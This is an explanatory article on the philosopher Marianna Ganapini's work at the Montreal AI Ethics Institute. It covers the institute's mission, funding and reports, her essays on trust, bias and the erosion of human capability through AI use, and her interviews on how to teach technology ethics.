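# Marianna Ganapini at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute: Reports, Teaching and Ethics in Practice

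## Who is Marianna Ganapini, and what does the Montreal AI Ethics Institute do?

Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini is a philosopher at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte who studies trust, autonomy and risk in artificial intelligence. She also works with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI), where she became faculty director. MAIEI is a Canadian non-profit that publishes free material on AI ethics for readers without technical training. AI ethics is the study of the moral and social questions that AI raises, such as privacy, bias and who should be held responsible when an automated decision harms someone.

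Her work for the institute includes contributions to its State of AI Ethics reports, a column on teaching technology ethics, and writing and interviews on how organizations can act on ethical principles. She produced much of it with co-authors or in conversation with others, so a view that appears beside her name on the institute's website may belong to a colleague or a guest.

### Career and roles

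Ganapini received her doctorate from Johns Hopkins University in 2017. Her author page at the journal Argumenta, *Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini*, lists her main fields as philosophy of mind, epistemology (the theory of knowledge) and philosophy of AI. She taught at Union College in New York State, first as an assistant professor and then as an associate professor. While there, she joined "Thinking Fast and Slow in AI", an IBM research project led by Francesca Rossi, as technical coordinator and researcher for the college. She is now an associate professor in the philosophy department and the School of Data Science at UNC Charlotte.

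Her other roles are closer to industry and regulation. ForHumanity's *Marianna Ganapini* describes her as a fellow of the non-profit, which develops independent audits of AI systems. According to UNC Charlotte's *Marianna B. Ganapini*, she also co-founded LogicaNow, a consultancy on responsible AI, and belongs to two bodies that write AI standards, the International Organization for Standardization and the European committee CEN-CENELEC JTC 21.

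The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) listed Ganapini as a researcher in October 2020 and as faculty director by April 2021. She co-wrote Gupta, Royer and colleagues' *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, one of twelve contributors, with both Union College and MAIEI as her affiliations. An old MAIEI team page names only five staff, among them a philosophy undergraduate and a business development manager from McGill University, and Ganapini is the only one with "PhD" after her name. The faculty director's duties are less clear. The podcast Pondering AI also introduced her as the institute's instructional designer in *Ethical Control and Trust with Marianna B. Ganapini*, which fits her interest in teaching.

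Ganapini evidently remains connected to the institute, but it is uncertain whether, as of late 2026, she is still faculty director or does regular work in that role. In the latest report, *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 8)*, editors Butalid and Wright (2026) thank her by name in a list that mixes team members with "supporters and advisors" and gives no titles. She is not among the volume's contributors or the five-person team that produced it. UNC Charlotte still calls her faculty director, but the page is undated.

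### The institute

Abhishek Gupta and Renjie Butalid founded MAIEI in 2018. Gupta was a machine learning engineer who sat on an AI ethics review board at Microsoft, and Butalid worked at McGill's centre for entrepreneurship. Gupta had already been running public meetups in Montreal. In November 2017, a group of academics put the first draft of the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, online for public comment. The philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac, one of the drafters, recalls in McGill News' *Exploring the ethical implications of AI* that Gupta quickly organized seven meetings to go through the draft's seven principles. Gupta's team then wrote a report on the draft.

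The institute continued to hold public workshops and then write recommendations. In 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked for comments on the Santa Clara Principles, which set out how online platforms should explain their decisions to remove content. The institute based its reply on staff analysis and a workshop it held that July. It also responded to the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI. More recently, according to its *Insights & Perspectives*, the institute made an opening statement to a Canadian parliamentary committee studying the use of AI to set prices.

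Most of what MAIEI does, though, is publish. Its main products are:

- *The AI Ethics Brief*, a free newsletter. It was weekly at the time of the institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report, April 2021* (2021) and now comes out every two weeks. Issue 202 appeared on October 27, 2026.
- Research summaries, which are short plain-language accounts of published papers.
- The AI Ethics Living Dictionary, a guide to technical and social science terms for readers with no prior knowledge.
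- The State of AI Ethics Report, a survey of the field that has reached eight volumes.

The institute also runs a Learning Community, a programme in which participants work through AI ethics topics together. Under *Our Open Access Policy*, anyone may copy, translate or adapt the institute's original material if they credit the source.

The institute published six volumes of its report between June 2020 and February 2022, but the seventh came out only in November 2025. Gupta died on September 30, 2024, at the age of 31. Butalid, who had been building a start-up in digital assets and risk management, returned to lead the institute and dedicated the seventh volume to Gupta's memory. The institute's work has since shifted toward its newsletter and a column called AI Policy Corner. Both were appearing steadily in late October 2026, when the newest research summary on its website dated from May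 2025. Students at Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab write the column, so a good part of the institute's regular output now comes from a partner.

### Why literacy?

MAIEI describes its mission as "democratizing AI ethics literacy", by which it means helping people without technical training understand and judge how AI affects them and society. Its reasoning is roughly that AI affects nearly everyone, including people who never choose to use it, and that people affected by a technology should have a say in how it is built and governed. They cannot have a real say in something they do not understand, so on this view a society that wants to govern AI democratically has to spread that understanding well beyond engineers and officials.

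Gupta (2021) gives the fullest early statement of this view in *Why civic competence in AI ethics is needed in 2021*. He wrote it just after Google's dispute with the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, whom he believed the company had treated unjustly. His central term is civic competence, and his working definition of it is the ability of people from all walks of life to participate meaningfully in discussions of a subject. In his view, this requires them to understand the basic issues, know what others have already tried, and bring realistic ideas about what to do next.

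Gupta gives three reasons for wanting more of it. First, every AI ethics initiative, whether from government, industry, universities or civil society, has blind spots that follow from its membership, methods and funding, and a competent public can act as a counterweight. Second, no single expert group can anticipate how a system will affect people with different languages, abilities and histories. Gupta reports that participants in MAIEI's workshops made excellent suggestions that groups of experts had missed. Third, harms from AI are hard to monitor as they happen, and people who recognize the common patterns can notice them early and alert journalists or researchers.

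Four years later, Butalid made the argument more political in his foreword to the institute's *The State of AI Ethics Volume 7* (2025). He writes that AI literacy goes beyond knowing how the technology works to include being able to read a governance framework, knowing when a policy process is under way and knowing how to be heard in it. He cites a ranking that puts Canada 44th out of 47 countries in AI literacy, and argues that when people cannot take part in governing AI because they lack this literacy, the country has a "democratic deficit" as well as an educational one.

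The ranking comes from a study by the consulting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, and it is weaker evidence than Butalid suggests. He does not explain how the study measured literacy. A survey might well find that Canadians know little about AI tools without showing whether they could follow a public consultation, which is the skill he has in mind. A rank also shows only how a country compares with others, so a country can come 44th with a score close to the average if the scores are close together.

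In the foreword, Butalid describes a harder problem, a structural gap between those who build AI and those who live with it. He says governments run 30-day consultations in which civil society groups volunteer their expertise while companies send policy teams with lobbying budgets. He adds that good models of participation already exist, such as data cooperatives and city-level experiments in AI governance, but that mainstream processes keep excluding them. Public AI literacy might be necessary for democratic control of AI, but if he is right, it would be far from enough.

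Such understanding may not even be necessary, at least in the demanding form Gupta describes. Someone wrongly refused a benefit by an automated system knows something important about that system without having read any policy history. Gupta's own case for diversity depends on this kind of knowledge. A more defensible argument would be that people need some understanding to turn a grievance into a change in the rules, and that how much they need depends on how open the institutions are.

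The institute seems to have moved in this direction. Its 2026 call for contributors, *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 8 (2026)*, describes AI literacy as "civic resistance" and says that explaining how AI works is no longer enough, and that people also need help recognizing power and taking part in decisions about deployment. When the volume came out, Butalid commented in AIhub's *State of AI Ethics 2026 report released* (2026) on whether affected people have "meaningful authority to challenge those decisions". Institutions have to grant that authority, so a newsletter cannot provide it.

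These arguments are Gupta's and Butalid's. Ganapini also publishes through the institute, but in her essay in the seventh volume she starts from a different worry, that careless use of AI may wear down human abilities.

### Does it work?

There is reasonably good evidence that people read MAIEI's work. Butalid said the newsletter had over 20,000 subscribers in November 2025, up from the more than 15,000 given on the institute's *About* page. AIhub counted 91 contributors to the eighth volume. The institute's *Press* page lists more than sixty items from 2017 to 2024, including pieces from *MIT Technology Review*, the BBC and *Scientific American*. The list calls for some caution, since it also includes news stories about a Pentagon ethics official changing jobs, and coverage peaked in 2021.

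The institute reports its audience and activities, but no test of what readers learned and no count of how many later took part in a consultation. Subscriber numbers don't measure understanding, since a subscriber may not open the email, and people who sign up for a newsletter on AI ethics probably already know more about the subject than most. There is no known independent evaluation of the institute's effect on AI literacy, which is common among small non-profits because a proper study would be expensive. The central claim, that this kind of publishing makes people more able to take part in decisions about AI, therefore rests on plausibility and anecdote.

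Some of the anecdotes are useful. Dilhac credited Gupta's team with contributing to the success of the Montreal Declaration, and he was in a position to know, although he was also a collaborator. Gupta told McGill News that people took ideas from the meetups back to their workplaces and communities. Daniel Schiff, co-director of the Purdue lab, writes in the seventh volume that students who wrote AI Policy Corner have gone on to graduate school, industry and internships in elected officials' offices. Those students analysed policy documents every week under supervision, which taught them much more intensively than reading the finished column would, and they may have been heading for such careers anyway.

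### Money and independence

Gupta argued that the funding of AI ethics initiatives helps explain their blind spots. The same question applies to his own institute, which is funded by donations, paid newsletter subscriptions and corporate sponsorship. MAIEI says this funding lets it avoid advertising that tracks readers, and that it never puts its content behind a paywall.

The January 2021 report is the clearest case for examining the arrangement. On its download page, *The State of AI Ethics Report (Jan 2021)*, MAIEI names BCG GAMMA, part of the Boston Consulting Group, and Borealis AI, part of the Royal Bank of Canada, as supporters. Both had a commercial interest in how people think about responsible AI. MAIEI also lists the report's outside contributors there, including two Boston Consulting Group employees, one of them its chief AI ethics officer, and the interim head of Borealis AI.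 Gupta later became the consulting group's director for responsible AI.

MAIEI updated *Our Contributions Policy* six weeks before that report appeared. The policy states that funders will "in no instance" have control over the institute's mission, programmes or published content, explicitly including the State of AI Ethics reports. MAIEI also refuses money for lobbying on particular legislation and prefers gifts without conditions.

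That rule clearly forbids direct control, and there is no evidence that either sponsor broke it. The January 2021 report opened with a long essay by MIT researchers on Google's treatment of Gebru, so the institute was at least willing to publish sharp criticism of a large technology company, though Google was not a sponsor. The policy is weaker on indirect influence. It does not address whether a sponsor's employees can write for a report their employer is paying for, or whether editors might hesitate to criticize a company they hope will give again. The institute also does not disclose every donor. It will generally name anyone who gives $10,000 or more, but donors can ask to remain anonymous, and it then keeps their identity confidential unless the law requires otherwise. Readers of the January 2021 report could see who had paid for it and which contributors worked for the sponsors, but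 they could not check this for an anonymous gift.

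## What has she contributed to the State of AI Ethics reports?

The January 2021 report, like the other five early volumes, was mainly a digest. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics October 2020* (2020), Gupta wrote that it was nearly impossible to keep up with the new material appearing each week, and that his team had tried to pick out the most insightful. A typical chapter had a short introduction, "Go Deep" summaries of academic papers and "Go Wide" summaries of news articles. In July 2021 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021) added a section of original articles because readers had asked for more of the views of its staff and collaborators, who wrote them.

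The seventh volume, by contrast, is a collection of signed forewords and essays in five parts. The eighth takes the same form. *The State of AI Ethics Report* (2022), an overview page that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute has kept up to date, counts 62 contributions in the eighth volume.

According to a note in the digests, they combine summaries of other people's work with insights from the institute's own staff, so only the pieces Ganapini signed can safely count as hers. The October 2020 team page, for example, lists her as a researcher, but the contents list does not show who wrote the research summaries, so it is unclear which, if any, she wrote.

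Her signed work begins with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics January 2021* (2021), which already lists her as faculty director. She introduced its chapter on misinformation. Three months later, she introduced the chapter on fairness and justice in Volume 4 and summarized a paper on robots. Volume 5 has three pieces from Office Hours, her interview column on teaching technology ethics. Volume 6 has another, along with at least three of her research summaries. She wrote one of the introductory essays in Volume 7. Her name appears only in the acknowledgments of Volume 8.

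A biographical note in the January and April 2021 volumes partly clarifies the faculty director's role, stating that Ganapini managed curriculum development and public consultations.

### Misinformation, bias and trust

In her remarks on misinformation, Ganapini asks why people share false stories online. She draws on two psychology papers in the chapter to suggest that people may believe what suits them or their social group, which psychologists call motivated reasoning, or may not think very hard when they are on social media. But she adds that some people share stories they don't believe, to entertain their friends or show which side they are on. The point is not entirely new, since Neil Levy and Robert Ross warn in one of the papers that stated political beliefs can be a kind of cheerleading. But it is useful, because a fact-check may not stop people from sharing a story they never believed.

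She is more tentative about remedies. She mentions media literacy teaching in schools and Microsoft's tools for detecting fake videos, but leaves open how much content social media companies should remove. She argues that the platforms bear some responsibility for mob killings in India, but that it would be a mistake to blame the internet for a long-standing social problem.

In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021), Ganapini asks whether we should trust AI, and answers that it depends on whether we can make AI systems fair and just. She defines trusting someone as relying on them to achieve some goal, and says the people we trust must be both competent and respectful of our broad interests. A trustworthy AI system would therefore be reliable at its task and "mindful of our shared interests and values". Even an accurate system would not be trustworthy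 if it oppressed people.

By that standard, she thinks there are many reasons not to trust AI now. Organizations use algorithms to help decide who gets a college place, a job, a loan or an organ transplant, partly because they expect a machine to be more objective than a person. Ganapini argues that the algorithms have instead reproduced and amplified human biases. Some systems disadvantage disabled people because their designers built in a narrow idea of what is normal. She distinguishes this bias from deliberate targeting, citing the British government's contracts with the data analytics company Palantir, whose software had previously been used against minorities.

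She then describes three kinds of remedy. Developers can try to reduce bias in the training data, during training, or afterwards, for instance by rejecting the predictions a model is least certain about. Independent auditors can examine a system's code, how an organization uses the system, and the results. Legislators can set rules, and she saw some reason for optimism in the new Biden administration. But in Volume 7, her colleague Jimmy Huang describes the American AI plan of July 2025 as a low-regulation strategy.

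Her examples show that algorithms can discriminate, but not that they generally make bias worse. Showing that would require comparing them with human decision-makers on the same cases. The phrase "shared interests" is also problematic because a bank and a loan applicant may want different things from a credit score, and someone has to decide whose interests count.

The philosopher Mark Ryan raises a deeper objection in a paper that Andrea Pedeferri summarized for Volume 5. He argues that we can rely on AI but cannot trust it, because trust involves expectations about another's motives and AI has none. An algorithm cannot literally be "mindful" of anyone's interests. Ganapini could reply that the people who build and use it can be, and that they are the ones we are trusting. Her call for audits that look at how organizations use their systems fits that reply well.

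### What she adds to other people's papers

Research summaries are mostly exposition, but many end with a comment headed "Between the lines", where the summarizer can disagree or go further. The best example of Ganapini doing so is in the sixth volume (Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2022), where she summarizes a paper by Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma on medical "black box" algorithms, meaning systems whose inner workings no human can fully examine. Durán and Jongsma argue that partial explanations of such a system do not remove the problem, but that evidence of its reliability, meaning that it gives correct answers most of the time, can justify believing its results. Even then, they say, a doctor should not follow its recommendations blindly.

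To make sense of this, Ganapini distinguishes doxastic trust, which is believing what a source tells you, from pragmatic trust, which is treating what it tells you as enough reason to act. The two may need different amounts of evidence. A doctor might reasonably believe an algorithm that says a patient probably has a certain disease, but still want to know more before starting a dangerous treatment. Ganapini also criticizes the paper's indicators of reliability as "still quite unclear".

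Ganapini proposes asking when AI is "trust-conducive", meaning that it leads people to trust each other more. She thinks doctors who use a trustworthy system will become more skilful and that patients will see them that way, but she offers no evidence for this prediction. Patients might just as easily credit the system rather than the doctor.

In the same volume she disagrees mildly with a paper by Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò. They want organizations to disclose the goals and values designed into an algorithm, the trade-offs made and how well it performs. They are sceptical of counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed their result, such as a higher income for a loan applicant. Ganapini likes the proposal but would keep those explanations too, since they can help show where something has gone wrong.

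In her 2022 summary of the medical paper, she took for granted that doctors would keep the experience they need to judge an algorithm and overrule it safely. By 2025 she was worried that using AI might itself take that experience away.

### The capability-erosion feedback loop

That worry is central to "Philosophy, AI Ethics, and Practical Implementations", her short essay at the front of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's seventh volume. She begins with what she sees as a stale argument between two camps. Enthusiasts present AI as a source of efficiency and competitive advantage, and treat ethics as an obstacle. Sceptics concentrate on harms such as discrimination, lost privacy, cheap labour and environmental damage. She argues that if ethics only means restraint and opportunity only means more adoption, companies will either resent ethics or decide AI is too risky to use.

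Her way out is to claim that AI's long-term economic success depends on whether it makes people's lives better. The danger is what she calls a "capability-erosion feedback loop", in which using sophisticated AI causes people to lose capabilities that AI needs if it is to remain valuable. She describes three:

- **Economic:** AI automates jobs without creating equivalent chances to develop new abilities, so workers lose both income and skills.
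- **Cognitive:** People hand over their thinking to AI and become worse at evaluating its output, including at spotting hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Meanwhile they depend on it more.
- **Psychological:** AI systems choose what people watch, read and buy, and begin to do things such as writing and painting better than people can.

Only the cognitive loop is complete as she states it, because the harm to people leads back to AI. People who cannot check AI's answers will let more errors through, which makes AI less useful to them. In the economic case, she describes a real harm to workers but doesn't say how it harms AI. She might have argued that poorer workers buy less, or that companies eventually run out of experts to supervise their systems. The psychological case is even vaguer because she doesn't name the capability that people lose. It could be the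 ability to form their own preferences, without which recommendation systems can't learn anything useful from their choices.

### What is the evidence?

Ganapini says research shows that people often delegate thinking to AI, but she does not describe any of that research. There is now some good evidence on part of the cognitive loop.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. It compared examinations that doctors carried out without the tool, 795 before its introduction and 648 after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within about three months. The study was observational, so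 changes in workload or in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which 52 programmers, most of them junior, were asked to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those without one, and were not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is close to the ability that Ganapini thinks is at risk. The study was small, though, and it tested whether people learned a new skill, not whether they lost one they already had.

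The tool's design seems to matter a great deal. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Students whose version gave hints written with teachers' help and held back the answers did 127% better in practice, and the harm on the exam largely disappeared.

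AI use does not always wear down people's abilities. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues compared a carefully designed AI tutor with a well-taught physics class, using 194 Harvard students. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The danger likely comes from tools that do the work people need to practice to stay competent.

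These studies measured what happened to people's skills, but none tested the last step of the loop, whether AI became less valuable as a result.

### What if AI no longer needs checking?

That last step may not hold if AI becomes reliable enough. Ganapini called AI tools "at times wildly unreliable" in November 2025, and models have improved considerably since. Few people worry that they can no longer check a calculator by hand. If an AI system is always available and misses fewer growths than any doctor, some decline in doctors' unaided skill might be acceptable.

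She has a partial, practical answer. Rare errors can still be serious, and people who almost never see one may stop looking. Someone also has to decide what to ask for and whether the result serves its purpose, which is a different skill from catching false statements. But this answer weakens as systems improve, and it will probably fail for some tasks well before others.

The stronger answer is that some human capabilities matter whether or not AI needs them. Ganapini leans toward this when she writes of "the good life" and proposes asking which human capabilities a system will expand, and "for whom". Her language recalls the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, though she names neither. On this approach, we should judge how well people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be, not by income or satisfaction alone. In Sen's well-known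 example, a person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the first could have chosen to eat. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including practical reason and the use of imagination and thought, and holds that a just society must secure at least a minimum of each for everyone. Sen has declined to endorse a fixed list and would leave the choice to public discussion.

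This gives Ganapini's question substance, but it also complicates her position. In this tradition, a capability depends on a person's circumstances as well as their skills. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer may be able to do more with an AI adviser, even if they never learn any law. On this view, whether losing a skill is bad depends on whether the skill was part of something people have reason to value, and whether they still have a real choice. A novelist who lets AI write her letters has given up little, but a student who never learns to construct an argument may have lost something she can't easily get back.

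This answer has a drawback too. Ganapini appealed to companies by arguing that protecting human capabilities is good for AI's own future. If capabilities matter in themselves, they may be worth protecting even when doing so is bad for business, and then the conflict between innovation and ethics returns.

It may return even if her loops are real. A company that replaces its trainees with AI keeps all the savings, while the shortage of experienced workers ten years later falls on the whole industry. Each company could act sensibly and still help bring about the result she fears. Butalid comes closer to this view in his foreword to the same volume, where he describes AI governance as fundamentally about power. Ganapini writes little in her essay about people whose interests really conflict.

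### Her three proposals

Ganapini ends with three practical suggestions. Organizations buying AI should insist on "upskilling-by-design", those evaluating AI should track wellbeing alongside other measures, and designers should build interfaces that develop judgment and skill instead of replacing them.

The suggestion about interfaces has the best support. Both AI groups of Turkish students used the same underlying model, and changing how it responded removed most of the harm. Such an interface may be hard to sell, though, since people who are short of time usually want the answer.

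The procurement idea could also work, because a large buyer can demand things that individual employees can't. She does not say what a contract should require. A hospital might, for example, require a supplier to support regular sessions in which doctors work without the tool, and to report how well the doctors do.

Tracking wellbeing is the weakest of the three as it stands. She doesn't say how to measure it, and the obvious method, asking people how they feel, could miss the problem she describes. Workers may be happier with a tool that makes their job easier even as their skills decline. To detect that decline, an evaluation would have to test what people can still do without AI.

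She adds that companies which take this path will see "increased ROIs, as shown in this report", meaning higher returns on investment. Her essay gives no figure for this and points to no particular chapter. In his foreword, Butalid says the volume is not a "productivity analysis". The business evidence he cites there is an MIT report that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots are failing, which he attributes to learning gaps and poor integration. This is consistent with her view that investing in people's abilities pays off, but it concerns why projects fail. Supporting her claim would require comparing the returns of companies that built up their employees' skills with those of similar companies that did not.

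## How does she think technology ethics should be taught?

Ganapini tentatively suggests that teachers start with practical cases and introduce moral theory afterwards. She made this suggestion in 2021, in the first *Office Hours* column, and then mostly asked other people how they teach. The series has six numbered parts, the last from February 2022, and parts 2 to 6 are interviews with ten practitioners. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021) reprinted parts 2 to 4 in Volume 5 of its report. The latest entry in the institute's *Office Hours* archive is a January 2023 column on ChatGPT, which she wrote with two colleagues.

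### Why teach it, and how broadly?

In the first column, Ganapini argues that when we ask what kind of technology we want, we are also asking what kind of people we want to become. She thinks young people should have a voice in today's choices because they will live with the results. She also thinks teachers have a duty to help them reflect on technology, which she connects to the institute's aim of building civic competence. She recommends courses in college "and possibly even earlier".

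Her argument supports starting earlier more strongly than that wording suggests, since many people never go to college and technology affects them just as much. *A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools* (2026) describes a high school course built around case discussions, policy debates and role-play. Nearly 180 students took it in its first year, and 97.8% finished. That is encouraging, but the course carried college credit, which gave students another reason to stay, and the completion rate doesn't measure how much they learned.

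Karina Alexanyan works with a start-up that supplies AI lessons to American high schools. In Ganapini's *We interviewed 3 experts who teach Tech Ethics. Here's what we learned* (2021), she says the start-up's staff reported that many students avoid the subject because they assume it is only for future computer scientists. The staff also reported that when the start-up asked students to explain what they had learned to family or friends, the students had trouble finding anyone to discuss it with.

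Ganapini would teach the ethics of technology in general, not only AI. Her students were fascinated by social media and wrote papers on how it spreads misinformation and hate speech. Chris McClean, who leads digital ethics at the consulting firm Avanade, gives her view some support in Ganapini's interview *Exploring the under-explored areas in teaching tech ethics today* (2021), which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reprinted in Volume 6. He thinks people in the field spend a lot of time on privacy and responsible AI, and too little on mental health, personal dignity and the environment. A broader course would leave less time for each topic, though, and Ganapini's students lacked depth.

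### What went wrong in her classroom

Ganapini usually began with the main moral theories, such as consequentialism, which judges an act by its results, and deontology, which judges it by duties and rights. Then she presented case studies, which her students enjoyed and understood. But when she asked them to justify a verdict, for example that facial recognition is wrong, they struggled to use the theories and relied on intuitions they already had.

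She suggests two possible reasons. Applying general principles to technology may be very hard, as the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt has argued. Or the usual teaching order may be backward, and students might do better if they started with concrete examples and then connected them to concepts such as justice and fairness. She does not choose between these explanations, and she warns that her experience is limited to undergraduates at private colleges in the United States.

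Her students do not seem unusual. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Hedayati-Mehdiabadi of students in a computing ethics course at a small university in the American Midwest. The students had learned various ethical theories, but few used them when making hypothetical decisions, such as whether to deliver possibly faulty software to meet a deadline.

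*From Understanding to Creation* (2026) reports something similar from an AI literacy course. In the first assignment, 36% of students' ethical arguments were general worries based on sources such as intuition and media coverage. Another 55% used a framework from the course but did not trace any harm to a particular design choice. That framework concerned how systems manage information, not moral theory, so the difficulty may not be limited to courses that begin with consequentialism. This is slight evidence that applying general ideas to technology is hard whatever order the material is taught in.

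Relying on intuition can be reasonable, since philosophers also test theories against their intuitions about cases and sometimes reject a theory that conflicts with them. But a student who relies only on her intuition has no argument to offer someone who doesn't share it.

### One case, taught both ways

Suppose a school plans to install cameras at its gate that recognize pupils' faces, both to record attendance and to spot intruders.

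In a theory-first course, a student learns the theories before she hears about the cameras, and then has to work out what each theory implies about them. To reason as a consequentialist, she must estimate how many intruders the cameras would stop, how much time they would save and how often they would misidentify someone, and then compare them with a paper register and a locked gate. To reason as a deontologist, she must ask whether pupils have a right not to have their faces scanned, and whether consent means much when children have to attend. If the theories conflict, she also needs a way to decide between them. A student who can't do all this will probably write that the cameras are creepy and label that reaction "deontology".

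In a case-first course, the student gives her verdict before she has heard of either theory, and the teacher then changes the case. The teacher asks whether she would still object if the cameras never made a mistake. If she would, errors are not her main objection. The teacher then asks whether she would object to a staff member ticking off names at the gate. If she wouldn't, she may be worried about the permanent record, or about what the school could do with it later. The teacher introduces consent, rights and the weighing of consequences only after these questions, as general versions of distinctions the student has already made.

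This probably makes the theories easier to use, because the student can see what they are for. But she may only ever find theory that fits the verdict she started with. A classmate who unlocks his phone with his face may see nothing wrong with the cameras, and his reactions may never make him reconsider. Teaching theory first has an advantage here, because a principle he has already accepted can commit him to a conclusion he dislikes. A good teacher would go back and forth between theory and cases, so the starting point may matter less than how much practice students get at connecting them.

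### What do other teachers do?

Ganapini asked her interviewees what they teach, which techniques work and what is missing, but not whether theory or cases should come first. Their answers are therefore only indirect evidence about her idea, and they are based on experience, not measured results. The sample of ten is also not neutral, since three belong to ForHumanity, the auditing non-profit where she is a fellow, and several sell ethics training or advice.

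Most of them favour practical work. In Ganapini's *What's missing in the way Tech Ethics is taught currently?* (2021), Heather von Stackelberg of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute describes having people write a full proposal for a machine learning project, in which they must make decisions and give their reasons. This is useful practice in what Ganapini's students found hard. Von Stackelberg also discusses organizations with notable ethics failures, asking why they went wrong and what they should have done instead. Both methods need more time than busy professionals usually have.

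Mathew Mytka, who co-founded the training company Greater Than Learning, sees "little point" in teaching consequentialism or deontology to people who can't relate to them. He wants courses to simulate the pressure of making ethical decisions while building a product, so that people develop ethical "muscle memory". He thinks most courses don't cover how to raise a concern at work when you don't feel safe doing so. This differs from the problem Ganapini noticed, because an employee may be able to justify her objection and still keep quiet.

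Daniel Castaño, a law professor at the Universidad Externado de Colombia, is the clearest counterexample to Ganapini's suggestion that teaching theory first may be backward. He lectures on basic theory, then has students analyse case studies or review a technology product for legal and ethical problems, and he says this works well. Dorothea Baur, a consultant who teaches working professionals, also starts with ethics, but only very briefly. In Ganapini's *The Future of Teaching Tech Ethics* (2021), Baur says she spends most of her four or eight hours on uses of AI such as facial recognition and credit scoring. So how long students must wait to use theory may matter more than whether it comes first.

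Philip Walsh, who teaches philosophy at Fordham University, is happy to lecture and assign difficult texts. He has had more success with readings that make a claim than with those that survey a "landscape" of issues or summarize lists of principles, which he finds boring. For example, he pairs a podcast episode on algorithmic policing with a philosophy paper by Renée Bolinger. His experience suggests another explanation for what happened in Ganapini's classroom, which is that students need better theory, and don't necessarily need to be taught it later. An argument that the police should not use a certain algorithm gives a student reasons to accept or attack, rather than just the label she would get from a summary of deontology.

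The disagreement may partly come from whom they teach. Walsh and Castaño, whose courses seem most like Ganapini's, both lecture. Von Stackelberg and Mytka mainly train people with jobs, who, unlike most undergraduates, can draw on problems from their own work.

### Panai's "Stanislavsky projects"

Enrico Panai, a data and AI ethicist who taught digital humanities at the University of Sassari, offers the most developed alternative in Ganapini's *The "Stanislavsky projects" approach to teaching technology ethics* (2022). The name refers to the Russian director Konstantin Stanislavski, who trained actors to immerse themselves in their roles. Panai's method goes roughly as follows:

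1. Each participant describes a project they have done that used data and information.
2. Panai picks the projects that best suit his teaching goals, and divides the class into teams of three or four to work on the technical solution.
3. He questions their assumptions as they work. He asks about the consequences of their choices, but avoids the word "ethics".
4. While drawing their diagrams, they have to stop and take the role of the system's final users, or of others with a stake in it.
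5. In a debriefing afterwards, he introduces the philosophical terms for the choices they made.

Panai uses the order Ganapini proposes, with theory at the end, but he rejects "high-level case studies" as unrealistic. Most people he knows will never decide whether a city should use facial recognition, but they do choose the position of a button, the questions on a form or the type of chart in a report. He thinks each of these can be an ethical choice. In the school example, he might have students design the screen that a pupil sees when the camera fails to recognize her.

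Panai also has a different goal. He wants people to think ethically, not to learn an introduction to digital ethics, and points out that children learn to speak without studying linguistics. The comparison is a good one, but it also shows a possible gap in his method, because fluent speakers often can't explain why a sentence is wrong. Ganapini's students had similar trouble explaining why a technology was wrong. Unless the debriefing is thorough, practice may improve people's judgment without making them better at defending it. Voters and others also have to decide the large questions that Panai sets aside.

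### Is there evidence that these methods work?

No study appears to have directly tested Ganapini's suggestion by teaching the same theories and cases in both orders. The existing studies mostly compare more and less active teaching, and *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), which concerns the more mathematical side of computer science, still calls for a comparison of teaching methods. Researchers could test the suggestion fairly simply by randomly assigning classes to one order or the other, giving everyone an unfamiliar case at the end, and having markers who don't know which class a student was in grade the reasons students give.

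*Engineering Students as Co-creators in an Ethics of Technology Course* (Bombaerts, Doulougeri and colleagues, 2021) compared two versions of a compulsory first-year course at Eindhoven University of Technology. In one, students attended lectures on ethical theories and analysed cases they had no personal involvement in. In the other, 180 students worked in groups of five on real problems from outside organizations, such as how to use sensors in a smart house without invading privacy, and met the organizations' representatives four times in nine weeks. The second version did more for students' intrinsic motivation and communication skills, but students reported no more progress in other skills, and staff found it more work. The results support Mytka and Panai on motivation, but not on ethical reasoning.

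In *Comparison of case-based learning and traditional lecture in teaching residents*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) taught junior doctors at two Chinese hospitals about research misconduct, using case discussions or lectures in sessions of about an hour and a half. They compared 149 matched doctors from each hospital. Median knowledge scores rose from 35 to 48 with case discussions and from 32 to 48 with lectures. The share who approved of at least one kind of misconduct fell from 36.9% in both groups to 4.7% with discussions and 7.4% with lectures, a final difference of four people. The study was not randomized, and the lecture group saw the same slides, including the cases. It suggests that discussing cases may change attitudes slightly more than hearing about them, but it doesn't show whether cases should come before theory.

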